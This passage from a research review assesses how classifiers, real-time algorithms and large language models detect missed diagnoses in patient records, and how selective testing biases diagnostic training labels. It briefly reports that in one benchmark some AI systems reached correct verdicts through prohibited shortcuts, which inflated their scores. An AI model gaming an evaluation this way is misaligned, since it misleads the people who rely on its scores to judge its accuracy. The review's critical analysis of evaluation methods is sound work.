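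These correlations are weak, and they would probably be weaker among ordinary visits, because half of the visits were chosen for their extreme scores. But the specialists often disagreed (kappa between 0.24 and 0.53), which limits how closely any score can match their ratings. If we treat those kappas as a rough measure of the ratings' reliability, the usual correction would raise 0.358 to about 0.6, though this is very approximate because the kappas come from only 20 visits.

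The comments on individual cases are more informative. Doctors treated one high-scoring patient for a urinary infection until someone eventually raised the possibility of pneumonia, and the patient then died. They treated another for liver failure and missed pneumonia. But in another high-scoring case, the pneumonia had probably developed after admission. When a high-scoring case was obviously not an error, the reason was usually a wrong code or a very complicated illness, and less often a failure of the model.

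The infection model learns from what doctors usually record, so its predictions reflect ordinary practice. The method can therefore find a doctor who departs from the usual diagnosis, but if most doctors overlook a disease in the same kind of patient, the model's predictions will differ little from the records.

### An algorithm that runs during the hospital stay

In *Performance of an Ehr-Embedded Prediction Algorithm for Identifying Diagnostic Errors*, Goyal, Dalal and colleagues tested an algorithm on current patients at a community hospital in Boston. Every 15 minutes it searched each patient's record and set a green, yellow or red flag. Two clinicians reviewed 175 of the 1,721 patients eligible between July and December 2022 and found 33 diagnostic errors, 16 of them harmful.

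The high-risk group included 63 percent of the patients with harmful errors, but also half of those without. The algorithm's positive predictive value was 11 percent and its negative predictive value 93 percent. Because 91 percent of the reviewed patients had no harmful error, a patient outside the high-risk group was only slightly less likely to have had one than a patient picked at random. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the high negative predictive value could make the algorithm useful for ruling patients out, but this seems too generous.

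When the clinicians also considered how uncertain the admission and discharge diagnoses were, sensitivity rose to 75 percent and specificity to 64 percent. But the discharge diagnosis is known too late to help warn clinicians. The original risk groups had the same limitation, because they depended on the share of the whole stay that a patient spent under each colour. Although the algorithm ran in real time, the test measured how well it could sort patients at the end of their stay.

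### Few tests in other hospitals

As next steps, Zimolzak and colleagues proposed adding the text of the notes, labelling more charts, and testing the classifiers on an independent population. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) have since combined triggers with large language models, which can read the notes directly. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the two VA classifiers, or of Tabaie's word model, in another health system.

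Medical AI models often lack external validation. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found external or multicentre validation in only 15 of the records it analysed, or 5.5 percent. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that even tests on held-out data from the same source almost always overstate how well a model will do in practice. A classifier trained to find errors has more ways to fail than most models, because a new hospital has different reviewers as well as different patients and coding habits. If the classifier does badly there, it may have learned patterns specific to the VA, or the two sets of reviewers may have different standards.

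*A data and knowledge cross-level fusion-driven learning framework for detecting missing diagnosis* reports results from six Chinese hospitals, but its model looks for conditions that doctors left off the discharge list, an omission that can reduce what an insurer pays. The doctors may have diagnosed and treated those conditions correctly.

An outside test of the dizziness classifier would be hard to arrange, even with willing partners. A health system a tenth the size of the VA would have about four flagged visits a year, so it would need some 20 years to collect as many charts as Zimolzak and colleagues started with. Several systems would have to pool their charts and train their reviewers together, or the researchers would have to choose a broader trigger.

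## Language models as reviewers of patient records

A classifier has to learn to recognise errors from charts that clinicians have labelled, and the VA team had fewer than 200 of them. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so researchers can give it a patient's notes, along with the kind of written instructions a human reviewer gets, and ask whether there was an error. They still need labelled charts to measure how often its answers are right.

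### One prompt and three triggers

Emergency physicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital network in Massachusetts, tested this approach on charts flagged by three triggers. Their first results, from ten emergency departments, appeared in an October 2025 preprint, *Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis*. Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) judged each chart using a prompt that incorporated the Safer Dx Instrument. Physicians' judgments of the same charts served as the reference standard. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

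| Trigger | Charts with an error | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 72 hours and admission | 21 of 190 | 85.7% | 56.8% | 19.8% | 97.0% |
| Return within 10 days and intensive care | 5 of 28 | 100% | 43.5% | 27.8% | 100% |
| Ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 18 of 97 | 55.6% | 64.6% | 26.3% | 86.4% |

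The perfect sensitivity for the 10-day trigger rests on five errors, and its 95 percent interval starts at 57 percent.

*Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*, a conference abstract from May 2026, has the same figures. The journal article by Marks and colleagues, which followed in June, covers nine hospitals, leaves out the 10-day trigger and adds five more models, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed.

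### How much a flag raises the odds

In the journal article, 21 of the 191 charts from the 72-hour trigger contained an error. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 18 of those 21, but also 75 of the 170 charts without an error. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which a flag multiplies the odds of an error:

likelihood ratio = (18/21) / (75/170) = 0.857 / 0.441 ≈ 1.94

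The preprint's percentages give a likelihood ratio of 1.98. Either way, a flag roughly doubles the odds of an error, from 21:170 to 18:75, which raises the probability from 11 percent to about 19 or 20 percent. For patients who moved from a ward to intensive care, the ratio is only 1.57. The VA dizziness classifier seemed to reach about 13, though that figure included the charts it had trained on.

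Claude Sonnet 4's negative predictive value of 97 percent is high partly because 89 percent of these charts had no error. A model that flagged charts at random would reach about 89 percent. If half the charts contained errors, Claude Sonnet 4's negative predictive value would be about 80 percent, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The model's flags were of some use. Of the 98 charts it left unflagged, 3 percent contained an error, compared with 11 percent of all charts. A physician who read only the flagged charts would find an error in about one in five, instead of the one in nine they would find by reading every chart. Ignoring the unflagged charts was riskier for transfers to intensive care, where 8 of the 59 contained an error.

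### Half the reading time, but not all the errors

According to the preprint's abstract, reading only the charts the model flagged cut review time by up to 50 percent "without missed errors for these triggers". Only the 10-day trigger had no missed errors. For that trigger, the model flagged 18 of 28 charts, which saved about a third of the reading. The 50 percent saving came from the 72-hour trigger, where the model missed three of the 21 errors. It also missed eight of the 18 errors among the transfers.

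Marks and colleagues omit the claim from their conference abstract and instead estimate the time saved if the model must find at least 80 percent of the errors. At five minutes a chart, reading time would fall from 24 hours to 12.2, but as many as seven of the 39 errors could be missed. They used Claude Sonnet 4 for the returns and GPT-5 for the transfers because each saved the most time on those charts. They also chose the cutoffs using the same charts they used to measure the savings. Results on new charts would probably be worse.

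The preprint gives two sample sizes, 357 encounters in one place and 317 in another. The difference is 40, the number of charts in a separate review of a fourth trigger, so the larger figure probably includes them. (The counts in the table add up to 315, which leaves two charts unexplained.)

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a model makes a clinician's work safer only if the two don't fail on the same cases. But a physician who reads only the charts the model flags can't correct its misses, even if she would have recognised every one. A department could have her read a random sample of the unflagged charts, which would at least give an estimate of how many diagnostic errors the model misses.

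### Six models on the same charts

Marks and colleagues gave all six models the same prompt and charts. They last used the models in March 2026. The table shows how many errors each model found and, in brackets, how many error-free charts it flagged.

| Model | Released | 72-hour returns: 21 errors, 170 error-free charts | Transfers to intensive care: 18 errors, 79 error-free charts |
|---|---|---|---|
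| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 18 (75) | 10 (28) |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 12 (57) | 6 (5) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 9 (29) | 1 (2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 13 (52) | 4 (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 15 (72) | 4 (11) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 10 (35) | 4 (10) |

For the 72-hour returns, the models had similar likelihood ratios (1.7 to 2.5), so they differed mainly in how readily they called something an error. The areas under the curve, based on the probability each model gave for every chart, were also similar (0.65 to 0.73). GPT-5 scored higher than the other models on the transfers, with an area of 0.82, but that result depends on 18 errors, and the team did not adjust for making several comparisons.

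The two 2026 models did no better overall than Claude Sonnet 4. This is weak evidence that progress has stalled, because the team had refined the prompt using Claude Sonnet 4, did not adapt it to the other models, and ran each model only once per chart.

The team also measured how closely each model agreed with individual physicians, using Gwet's AC1. GPT-5 mini scored highest (0.75), close to the average agreement between two physicians (0.78), although it found only 10 of the 39 errors. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most errors, 28, but had the lowest agreement (0.31). Agreement that nothing went wrong raises AC1, as it did in the Swiss inpatient study. If a physician saw an error in 13.5 percent of charts, a program that never flagged anything would score about 0.85 against that physician. A hospital that chose the model with the highest agreement with physicians could therefore get one that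 finds few errors.

The physicians were not very consistent either. Two of them read each chart, and they agreed on 236 of 288 (AC1 = 0.77). Those figures imply that kappa was only 0.1 to 0.2 and that both physicians independently saw an error in only about nine charts. The other 30 or so errors would then have come from the 52 charts on which they disagreed.

On these numbers, one physician's first reading would have caught about 24 of the 39 errors on average and wrongly flagged about 11 of the other 249 charts. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as sensitive, catching 28 errors, but it wrongly flagged 103 charts. The comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because their verdicts helped determine the final label and they could look at parts of the record that the models did not receive.

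### Counting a model's verdicts as errors

The fourth trigger in the preprint used rules to find patients who returned and were admitted within nine days with a condition for which good emergency care matters, then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify each case as a missed opportunity for diagnosis (MOD) or not. Both abstracts report that this trigger "identified 110 MODs" among 207 encounters, but these were the model's classifications. A physician who didn't know those classifications reviewed a sample of 40 charts, and the results suggest that about 45 percent of the flagged cases were real, which would mean about 50 MODs and 60 false alarms.

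Even the estimate of 50 is imprecise. If half of the 40 charts were flagged ones, the 45 percent represents nine charts out of 20, and the number of real errors among the 110 could be anywhere from about 28 to 72. The review found no errors in the unflagged charts it sampled, but with a sample of 20, there could still be up to 16 errors among all 97 unflagged charts.

If a hospital skipped the physician's review and used the 110 verdicts as labels to test a newer model, the test would measure agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 and count any correction of that model's errors as a mistake. An exact copy of Claude Sonnet 4 would get a perfect score. A much better program that flagged only the 50 real errors would seem to have missed 60.

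Using several models as judges is safer than using one if they make different mistakes, but they may well share some. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test of 750 cases from real hospital records. The questions are about past care, such as whether staff followed a protocol. Several models applied rules written by clinicians to produce the reference verdicts, which the team calibrated against clinicians' blinded reviews of a subset. The 16 systems tested, which used frontier and open-weight models, matched 65.3 to 76.1 percent of the verdicts.

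Those scores are only as reliable as the reference verdicts. If the judging models and the tested system make the same mistake, the system's wrong answer counts as correct unless the case was in the clinicians' subset. This is less of a risk for questions about a protocol, which has clear written rules, than for questions about whether a doctor should have considered a stroke.

Chatrath and colleagues also let the systems answer that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous. Every system gave definite answers too often in such cases. Allowing such answers could be particularly useful for missed diagnoses, since many charts don't contain enough information for a fair verdict. Some correct verdicts came from investigations that had taken a prohibited shortcut, and excluding these verdicts lowered the systems' scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

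A hospital can still use model verdicts to estimate how many errors its records contain, as long as physicians read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged charts. The verdicts would then serve the same purpose as the risk groups in the Boston inpatient study, and the error rates would come from the physicians.

### Work at other hospitals

*Using LLMs to identify opportunities to improve diagnostic processes* (2025), a project proposal from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a similar test for inpatients, with prompts for the 2024 models Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Pairs of physicians at UCSF were already reviewing ten cases a month in which a patient had died, moved to intensive care or needed an emergency team. Each review took up to 45 minutes, compared with a median of five minutes at Beth Israel Lahey, so automating them could save much more time per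 chart.

The project had more than 300 reviewed cases for comparison. Its only results so far were that the models' early reviews replicated the physicians' reviews but were "fairly unsophisticated". As of December 2026, there appear to be no published accuracy figures.

UCSF judged that false results would pose nearly no risk to patients, because the output would not direct care. But it also planned to send clinicians a "diagnosis cross-check" within 12 hours of an emergency call. Many of those patients would still be in hospital, so a mistaken suggestion could affect their treatment.

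Other researchers have used language models for narrower tasks. Carter and Burke (2025), in *2025 SGIM Annual Meeting Abstract Spotlight*, describe a system that compares the admission note with later evidence of a blood clot in a vein or the lungs. It found 63 potential missed opportunities in more than 10,000 admissions. It read notes with 98 percent accuracy and scans with 97 to 99.7 percent, so it can extract facts reliably, but someone still has to judge whether the admitting doctor should have suspected the clot.

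UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026), a newsletter on diagnosis research, summarises a study in which a model detected bloodstream infections from intravenous lines at least as accurately as diagnosis codes and chart review. In another study it covers, a model searched notes for why patients had not had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test, and found a reason in 20 percent of cases. UCSF CODEX also reports that GPT-4o detected infections after bowel surgery with reasonable accuracy in 1,157 records, except for infections of the incision. A reviewer can identify an infection by checking test results and symptoms against a definition, but identifying a missed opportunity for diagnosis also requires judging what a competent doctor would have done.

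### Errors planted in notes

Researchers can avoid arguments over the right answer by planting the error themselves. *Medmarks* (2026) describes MEDEC, a widely used test of this kind with 3,848 clinical texts. Each text is either correct or has one wrong sentence. The five types of error include wrong diagnoses, wrong treatments and the wrong germ as the cause of an infection. In one short example, an overactive enzyme suggests gout, but the planted sentence gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria, an unrelated inherited disease.

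Some MEDEC texts come from medical exam questions and others from real notes at University of Washington hospitals. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tests several 2025 models on both kinds and compares them with two doctors from the original MEDEC study.

| Reader | Share of texts classified correctly |
|---|---|
| First doctor | 79.6% |
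| GPT-5, improved prompt | 78.5% |
| Second doctor | 71.6% |
| Grok 4 | 67.4% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% |

To improve the prompt, a program had GPT-5 attempt practice texts, compared its answers with the correct ones and rewrote the instructions. The practice texts all came from exam questions, yet accuracy on real hospital notes rose from 57.6 to 72.9 percent. Marks and colleagues might therefore have underestimated what their six models could do. But Myles and colleagues had 2,189 practice texts with known answers. Improving a prompt for missed diagnoses in the same way would require many reviewed charts, which are as scarce here as they are for training classifiers.

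A model can get a respectable score on planted errors without being able to tell correct notes from incorrect ones. Zhang and Beheshti (August 2026) showed this in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* by pairing each corrupted note with a correct version that differed by one sentence. The model saw each note separately and succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the corrupted note and cleared the correct one. Random guessing would succeed on 25 percent of pairs.

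Of 15 open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, 13 averaged below 25 percent across four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The best, Qwen 3-32B, reached 28.0 percent. The open-weight models were fairly small and from older generations. GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, got both notes right in 42.3 percent of pairs in the only set it was tested on.

A model can get a high F1 score even if it rarely tells correct notes from corrupted ones. Gemma 3-4B, one of the smaller models, flagged 94.2 percent of the corrupted notes but cleared only 7.2 percent of the correct ones, and it judged both notes correctly in 4.6 percent of pairs. Yet it had one of the three highest F1 scores on the MEDEC notes. On a test where half the notes contain an error, a program that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67 and fails every pair.

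A model can get both notes right in fewer than 25 percent of pairs and still distinguish them better than chance. Random guessing would get both right in 25 percent of pairs and both wrong in another 25 percent. Llama 3.1-70B got both right in 20 percent, and its sensitivity and specificity imply that it got both wrong in only about 5 percent. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was therefore right about four times out of five. Its success rate was low mainly because it gave both notes the same verdict in about three-quarters of the pairs.

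The models often cited the relevant sentence even when their verdict was wrong. On the MEDEC notes, when a model wrongly flagged both notes in a pair, the evidence it cited for the corrupted note overlapped with the planted sentence about 69 percent of the time on average. In 38 percent of these pairs, it cited the relevant sentence in both notes. A reviewer should therefore not take a model's quoting of a clinically important sentence as a sign that its verdict is correct.

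### A diagnosis that nobody considered

A planted error usually contradicts something else in the note. Suppose a correct note about the woman with dizziness records double vision, veering to the left and a suspected stroke, and a researcher changes the diagnosis to benign vertigo. The note still records the double vision and veering, and a model can detect that they don't fit the new diagnosis.

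If a doctor doesn't consider stroke in a dizzy patient, he may not ask about double vision or watch the patient walk, and then nothing in his note conflicts with a diagnosis of benign vertigo. To flag a possible error, the model has to identify which questions and tests are missing and assess whether they were needed.

Language models seem to be particularly weak at noticing missing information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check a clinical note against a transcript of the consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a flawed and a clean version, and measured how often the checker gave the flawed version the lower score, where chance is 0.5. Across eight setups of the checker, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one. In a separate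 study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several answers did not help much. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. One version of this method caught 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. It still missed most omissions, even though the transcript it was given contained every missing fact.

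A chart reviewer has no such transcript. A model could perhaps list the dangerous diseases that cause dizziness, then check whether the note mentions the questions and examinations that would help rule out each one. The list would have to come from medical knowledge. It would also have to be short, because most emergency notes leave out many questions a doctor could have asked, and flagging every gap would produce many false alarms.

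The planted-error tests also make the search easier in ways unrelated to medicine. The prompt printed in *MedErrBench* (2026) states that the text "is either correct or contains one error", and half of the English notes contain one. Among the 72-hour returns, only one chart in nine contained an error, and it could involve any disease. With different prompts for the two kinds of test, GPT-5 mini's average of sensitivity and specificity was 69 percent on planted errors, 63 percent on the 72-hour returns and 52 percent on the transfers to intensive care. Guessing would score 50 percent on each.

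## Training diagnostic models on records that contain missed diagnoses

Developers usually train a diagnostic aid on the diagnoses in past records. If doctors missed some patients' conditions, the training labels are wrong for exactly the kind of patients the aid is supposed to help.

### Counting undiagnosed patients as healthy

Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department and 100 of them have a certain disease. Doctors test 300 patients and find 80 of the 100. The other 20 go home untested, and the record lists them as healthy.

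A developer uses these records to compare two models. Model A flags 75 of the 80 ill patients whom doctors diagnosed, 15 of the 20 they missed, and no healthy patients. Model B flags all 80 diagnosed patients and nobody else.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients it really finds | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sensitivity according to the record | 94% | 100% |
| False alarms according to the record | 15 | 0 |
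| Positive predictive value according to the record | 83% | 100% |

Model B gets a perfect score because it matches the doctors' diagnoses exactly, but it could never help them find a patient they had missed. Model A is better because it finds 15 missed patients, but they count as false alarms in its score.

Training on these records causes a similar problem. Suppose 400 of the patients have nausea without chest pain, and 40 of those have the disease, but doctors find only 20. The true risk in this group is 10 percent, but a model trained on the codes will learn that it is 5 percent. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the model will learn the same wrong figure more precisely.

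Health records have selective labels, meaning that they show whether a patient has a disease only if clinicians chose to test for it. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers often label untested patients as negative. The alternative is to train only on tested patients, who are more likely to be ill. In a group of 1,000, for example, 27 percent of the 300 tested patients might be ill, compared with 3 percent of the 700 untested patients. A model trained only on the tested group has few examples of the kind of patients doctors send home without testing, and will tend to overestimate their risk.

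### Who gets tested for a heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for missed heart attacks among untested patients without assuming that a model's predictions about them were right. The study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022, covers 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015.

The disease was a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into these arteries and injects dye. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Doctors ordered at least one of these tests after 2.9 percent of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6 percent then received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted either treatment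 as a positive result.

One model was trained to predict positive test results from 16,405 variables, none recorded after the patient's arrival. Among tested patients held out of training, 1 percent of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk and 55 percent in the tenth with the highest. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks reasonable, but 62 percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. The evidence of over-testing is fairly direct, because every tested patient has a result.

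Under-testing is harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they had information the model lacked, such as how ill a patient looked. If the model's risk estimates were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added heart tracings to the model's data, its risk estimates fell for 97.5 percent of the patients who had tracings.

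They therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a blockage among untested patients over the next 30 days. They took a 2 percent chance of such an event as the level at which doctors should consider testing. The rate was 1.1 percent among untested patients overall, but 15.6 percent in the highest of ten risk bands and 6.8 percent in the second highest. These two bands contain only 0.9 percent of untested patients, or roughly 500 visits in the data reserved for evaluation.

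The doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. To test this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at high-risk patients who had not been given an electrocardiogram, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Of these patients, 4.3 percent had an event.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used a natural experiment. Some triage shifts send more patients for testing than others, and which shift a patient gets depends mostly on when she arrives. After adjusting for the hour, day, week and year, they found that arriving on a high-testing shift made no clear difference to patients' health on average. Among the highest-risk patients, however, the death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of a third.

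Doctors seemed to judge risk too simply. The model that best predicted whom they tested used 49 variables, while the best model of test results needed 224. Doctors also gave chest pain too much weight. On shifts with low testing rates, they ordered fewer tests for patients at every level of risk, so pressure to test less would probably cut useful tests along with wasteful ones.

### How far the heart attack study supports its conclusions

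An adverse event does not prove that a blockage was missed, because the deaths were from any cause and patients with a high predicted risk of heart disease are often ill in other ways. But the hospital's data omit non-fatal events treated at other health systems, so the true event rate could be higher.

The positive label is also a treatment decision. If cardiologists insert stents too readily, some of the "positive" tests found nothing worth treating. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that excessive stenting would make testing look more productive than it was, so it can't explain their finding of over-testing. But a model trained on this label still learns, in part, to predict whom cardiologists choose to treat.

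The natural experiment is valid only if shifts affect long-term health through testing alone. But a shift that tests more may also be more attentive in general. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that the benefit appeared only in high-risk patients, but those patients would gain most from attentive care of any kind.

The size of the benefit is hard to explain by testing alone. In one of the paper's comparisons, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9 percent chance of a test on the highest-testing shifts and a 16.8 percent chance on the lowest. That three-point gap could reduce deaths by 2.5 points only if about four in five of the extra tests saved a life. In another of the paper's models the gap is 26.5 points, but about one in every ten or eleven extra tests would still have to save a life. The finding that some high-risk patients needed a test is more believable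 than the estimate of how many lives testing would save.

The scale of under-testing is also uncertain, with Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimating the missing tests at 15.6 to 99.5 percent of the number doctors already perform. They found both over-testing and under-testing again in 4.4 million Medicare visits, though those data lacked heart tracings and shift times. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, had already concluded that doctors often fail to direct a common scan to the patients at greatest risk. That study depended more on its risk model being correct, whereas Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked theirs against later events.

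### A model that ranks untested patients backwards

Training only on tested patients can cause worse problems than exaggerated risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal heart tracings, 100 have a blockage that the tracing doesn't show. Doctors catheterise 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 because of symptoms or blood tests. Of the 105 catheterised patients, 57 percent have a blockage, compared with 4 percent of the 895 who weren't catheterised.

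Suppose doctors catheterise most patients with abnormal tracings and find a blockage in 40 percent, a lower rate than among the patients with normal tracings whom they test. A model given only the tracings will learn that a normal tracing indicates a higher risk than an abnormal one. This is true of the tested patients, but the reverse is probably true of everyone else.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) found signs in real data that models trained on tested patients can fail on untested ones. Three models were trained to predict stents or bypass surgery from the tracings of catheterised patients. Their area under the curve was 0.74 to 0.77 in those patients, but only 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing, for heart events and deaths within 30 days among untested patients.

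Schubert and colleagues then trained models on a Chinese dataset in which every patient had undergone catheterisation, each model using a different type of heart disease as its label. Some types, such as a completely blocked artery, usually change the tracing, but unstable angina, in which blood flow falls without killing heart muscle, may not. When they applied the blocked-artery model to untested American patients, the event rate rose from 2.7 percent in the lowest-scoring tenth to 30.5 percent in the highest. With the angina model, it fell from 34.3 to 5.7 percent.

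Selective testing may not be the whole explanation. The angina model also ranked catheterised American patients worse than chance for the same events (0.40). People with normal tracings tend to be healthier, so a model for detecting angina in normal tracings could give low scores to the patients most likely to die of something else.

### Dementia that goes unrecorded more often in some groups

Selective labels are particularly harmful if doctors miss a disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Unequal testing alone doesn't show that they do. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, studied 3.7 million emergency visits for complaints such as chest pain and fainting, and found that Black patients had lower odds of related tests than White patients. They suggest that White patients may be getting more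 unnecessary tests. Researchers need a measure of disease that doesn't depend on a doctor's decision to test if they are to distinguish over-testing from under-diagnosis.

Dementia is a well-documented example because a long-running US survey assesses older people's thinking and memory whether or not a doctor has raised a concern. Qian, Li and Chen (2026), in *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, linked the survey to Medicare bills for 3,429 people whose answers indicated dementia. They called a diagnosis timely if it appeared in the bills from three years before to one year after the first interview that indicated dementia.

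| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely diagnosis | 55.7% | 49.1% | 46.1% |
| Average delay when the diagnosis came late | 37 months | 44 months | 55 months |

After adjustment for age, sex and health, the odds of a timely diagnosis were 29 percent lower for Black people and 39 percent lower for Hispanic people than for White people. Differences in education accounted for about half of the gap for Black people and 62 percent for Hispanic people. The survey measure is also an estimate from an algorithm, but the algorithm was designed to work fairly across these groups.

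Counts of diagnosis codes can hide underdiagnosis in groups where a disease is more common. *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia* reports that dementia diagnoses in Medicare are more common among Black and Hispanic people than among White people, but the disease itself is also more common in those groups. According to figures collected by Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Black Americans are almost twice as likely as White Americans to have Alzheimer's disease but only 34 percent more likely to have a diagnosis in Medicare claims. Among people with the disease, Black patients would then be only about 70 percent as likely as White patients to have it on record. A model trained on the claims would rate Black patients as higher-risk on average but still underestimate their risk.

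### What each label teaches a model

In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of label matters. They used records from 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from all participants when they joined. The blood tests revealed signs of diabetes, chronic kidney disease and anaemia in people whose doctors may never have tested for them.

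| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result but no diagnosis or treatment on record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Fewer cases found by a model trained on recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

For the last row, Jeong and colleagues trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, giving both the same information from earlier records. They then checked the 10 percent of undiagnosed people whom each model ranked highest. To find one case of anaemia, a clinic would have to test 15 people chosen by the model trained on diagnoses, 11 chosen by the model trained on blood results, or 33 chosen at random.

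The models also selected different people for testing. For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 32 percent of the undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, while the model trained on blood results found 89 percent. The second model found more cases by selecting 74 percent of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, compared with 26 percent for the first. With either model, only about 3 percent of those selected had an abnormal result. The bias ran the other way for anaemia, which doctors were more likely to record in non-white participants and in people from the most deprived areas.

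Later diagnoses are a poor substitute for a blood test if doctors are slow to recognise the disease. Of the anaemia models, one trained on diagnoses over the next five years was the best at predicting those diagnoses but the worst at identifying who was anaemic on joining, so a developer who scored the models against later diagnoses would choose the wrong one for finding anaemia.

| Label | What a model learns | What the label hides |
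|---|---|---|
| Recorded code | Whom doctors diagnose | Ill patients whom nobody tested |
| Later event | Who soon comes to harm or gets a diagnosis | Disease that stays silent, care elsewhere, and harm from other causes |
| Reviewed missed opportunity | Which visits reviewers think a clinician mishandled | Disease that no clinician could have suspected, and visits nobody reviewed |
| Test given to everyone | Who has an abnormal result | Mistakes in the test or its threshold, and diseases with no suitable test |

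Reviewers' judgments about whether clinicians missed an opportunity to make a diagnosis are good labels for learning from past errors but less suitable for developing a diagnostic aid. If a stroke gave no noticeable sign, reviewers label it "no missed opportunity", so a model that detected it from a subtle pattern would be scored as wrong. These labels are also scarce, and reviewers often disagree about them.

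Expert judgement may still be the best label available when nobody can observe the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. The researchers scored predictions against the outcome for patients whose outcome was known, and against experts' guesses for the others. Keeping the two groups separate at least shows how much of a model's score depends on guesses.

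Results from a test given to everyone also need interpretation. Some of the extra diabetes cases in non-white participants may be due to the test, which can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* found that using separate thresholds for men and women on a blood test for heart damage identified additional patients, five times as many women as men. A condition found by a single test may also be temporary. Of the people with unrecorded anaemia whom UK Biobank tested again a few years later, only 26 percent were still anaemic.

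### Correcting for selective testing

Most developers don't have a test result for everyone, so researchers have tried to correct the existing labels using assumptions in place of the missing results.

One approach is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested. A tested patient who had a probability *e* of being tested counts as (1 − *e*)/*e* patients, so someone with a 20 percent chance counts as four. This requires data on everything that influenced both the decision to test and the patient's risk, and every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based on the tracing alone left the area under the curve at 0.38. Weights that also used the doctors' other reasons for testing raised it to 0.64, but real records seldom contain all of those reasons.

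Schubert and colleagues did equally well in the simulation by training only on the type of disease that the tracing could show. This approach needs labels that separate the types, and a model trained this way can't detect the other types.

Positive-unlabelled learning treats patients with a diagnosis as ill and everyone else as unknown. The simplest version assumes that every ill patient is equally likely to have a diagnosis on record. This was clearly false in UK Biobank, where the share of people with diabetic blood results who had a recorded diagnosis ranged from 20 to 98 percent, depending on other information in their files.

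Tran and colleagues accounted for differences between racial and ethnic groups by adding likely Alzheimer's cases to the training labels until the share of cases in each group matched an outside estimate of how common the disease is. Their model found 77 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 39 to 53 percent for models trained on the recorded labels. But the method relies on the outside estimates being accurate for the patients of one Los Angeles health system. The test cases also included people identified from related diagnosis codes and medicines, so a patient whose memory problems had never come up at a clinic would still count as healthy.

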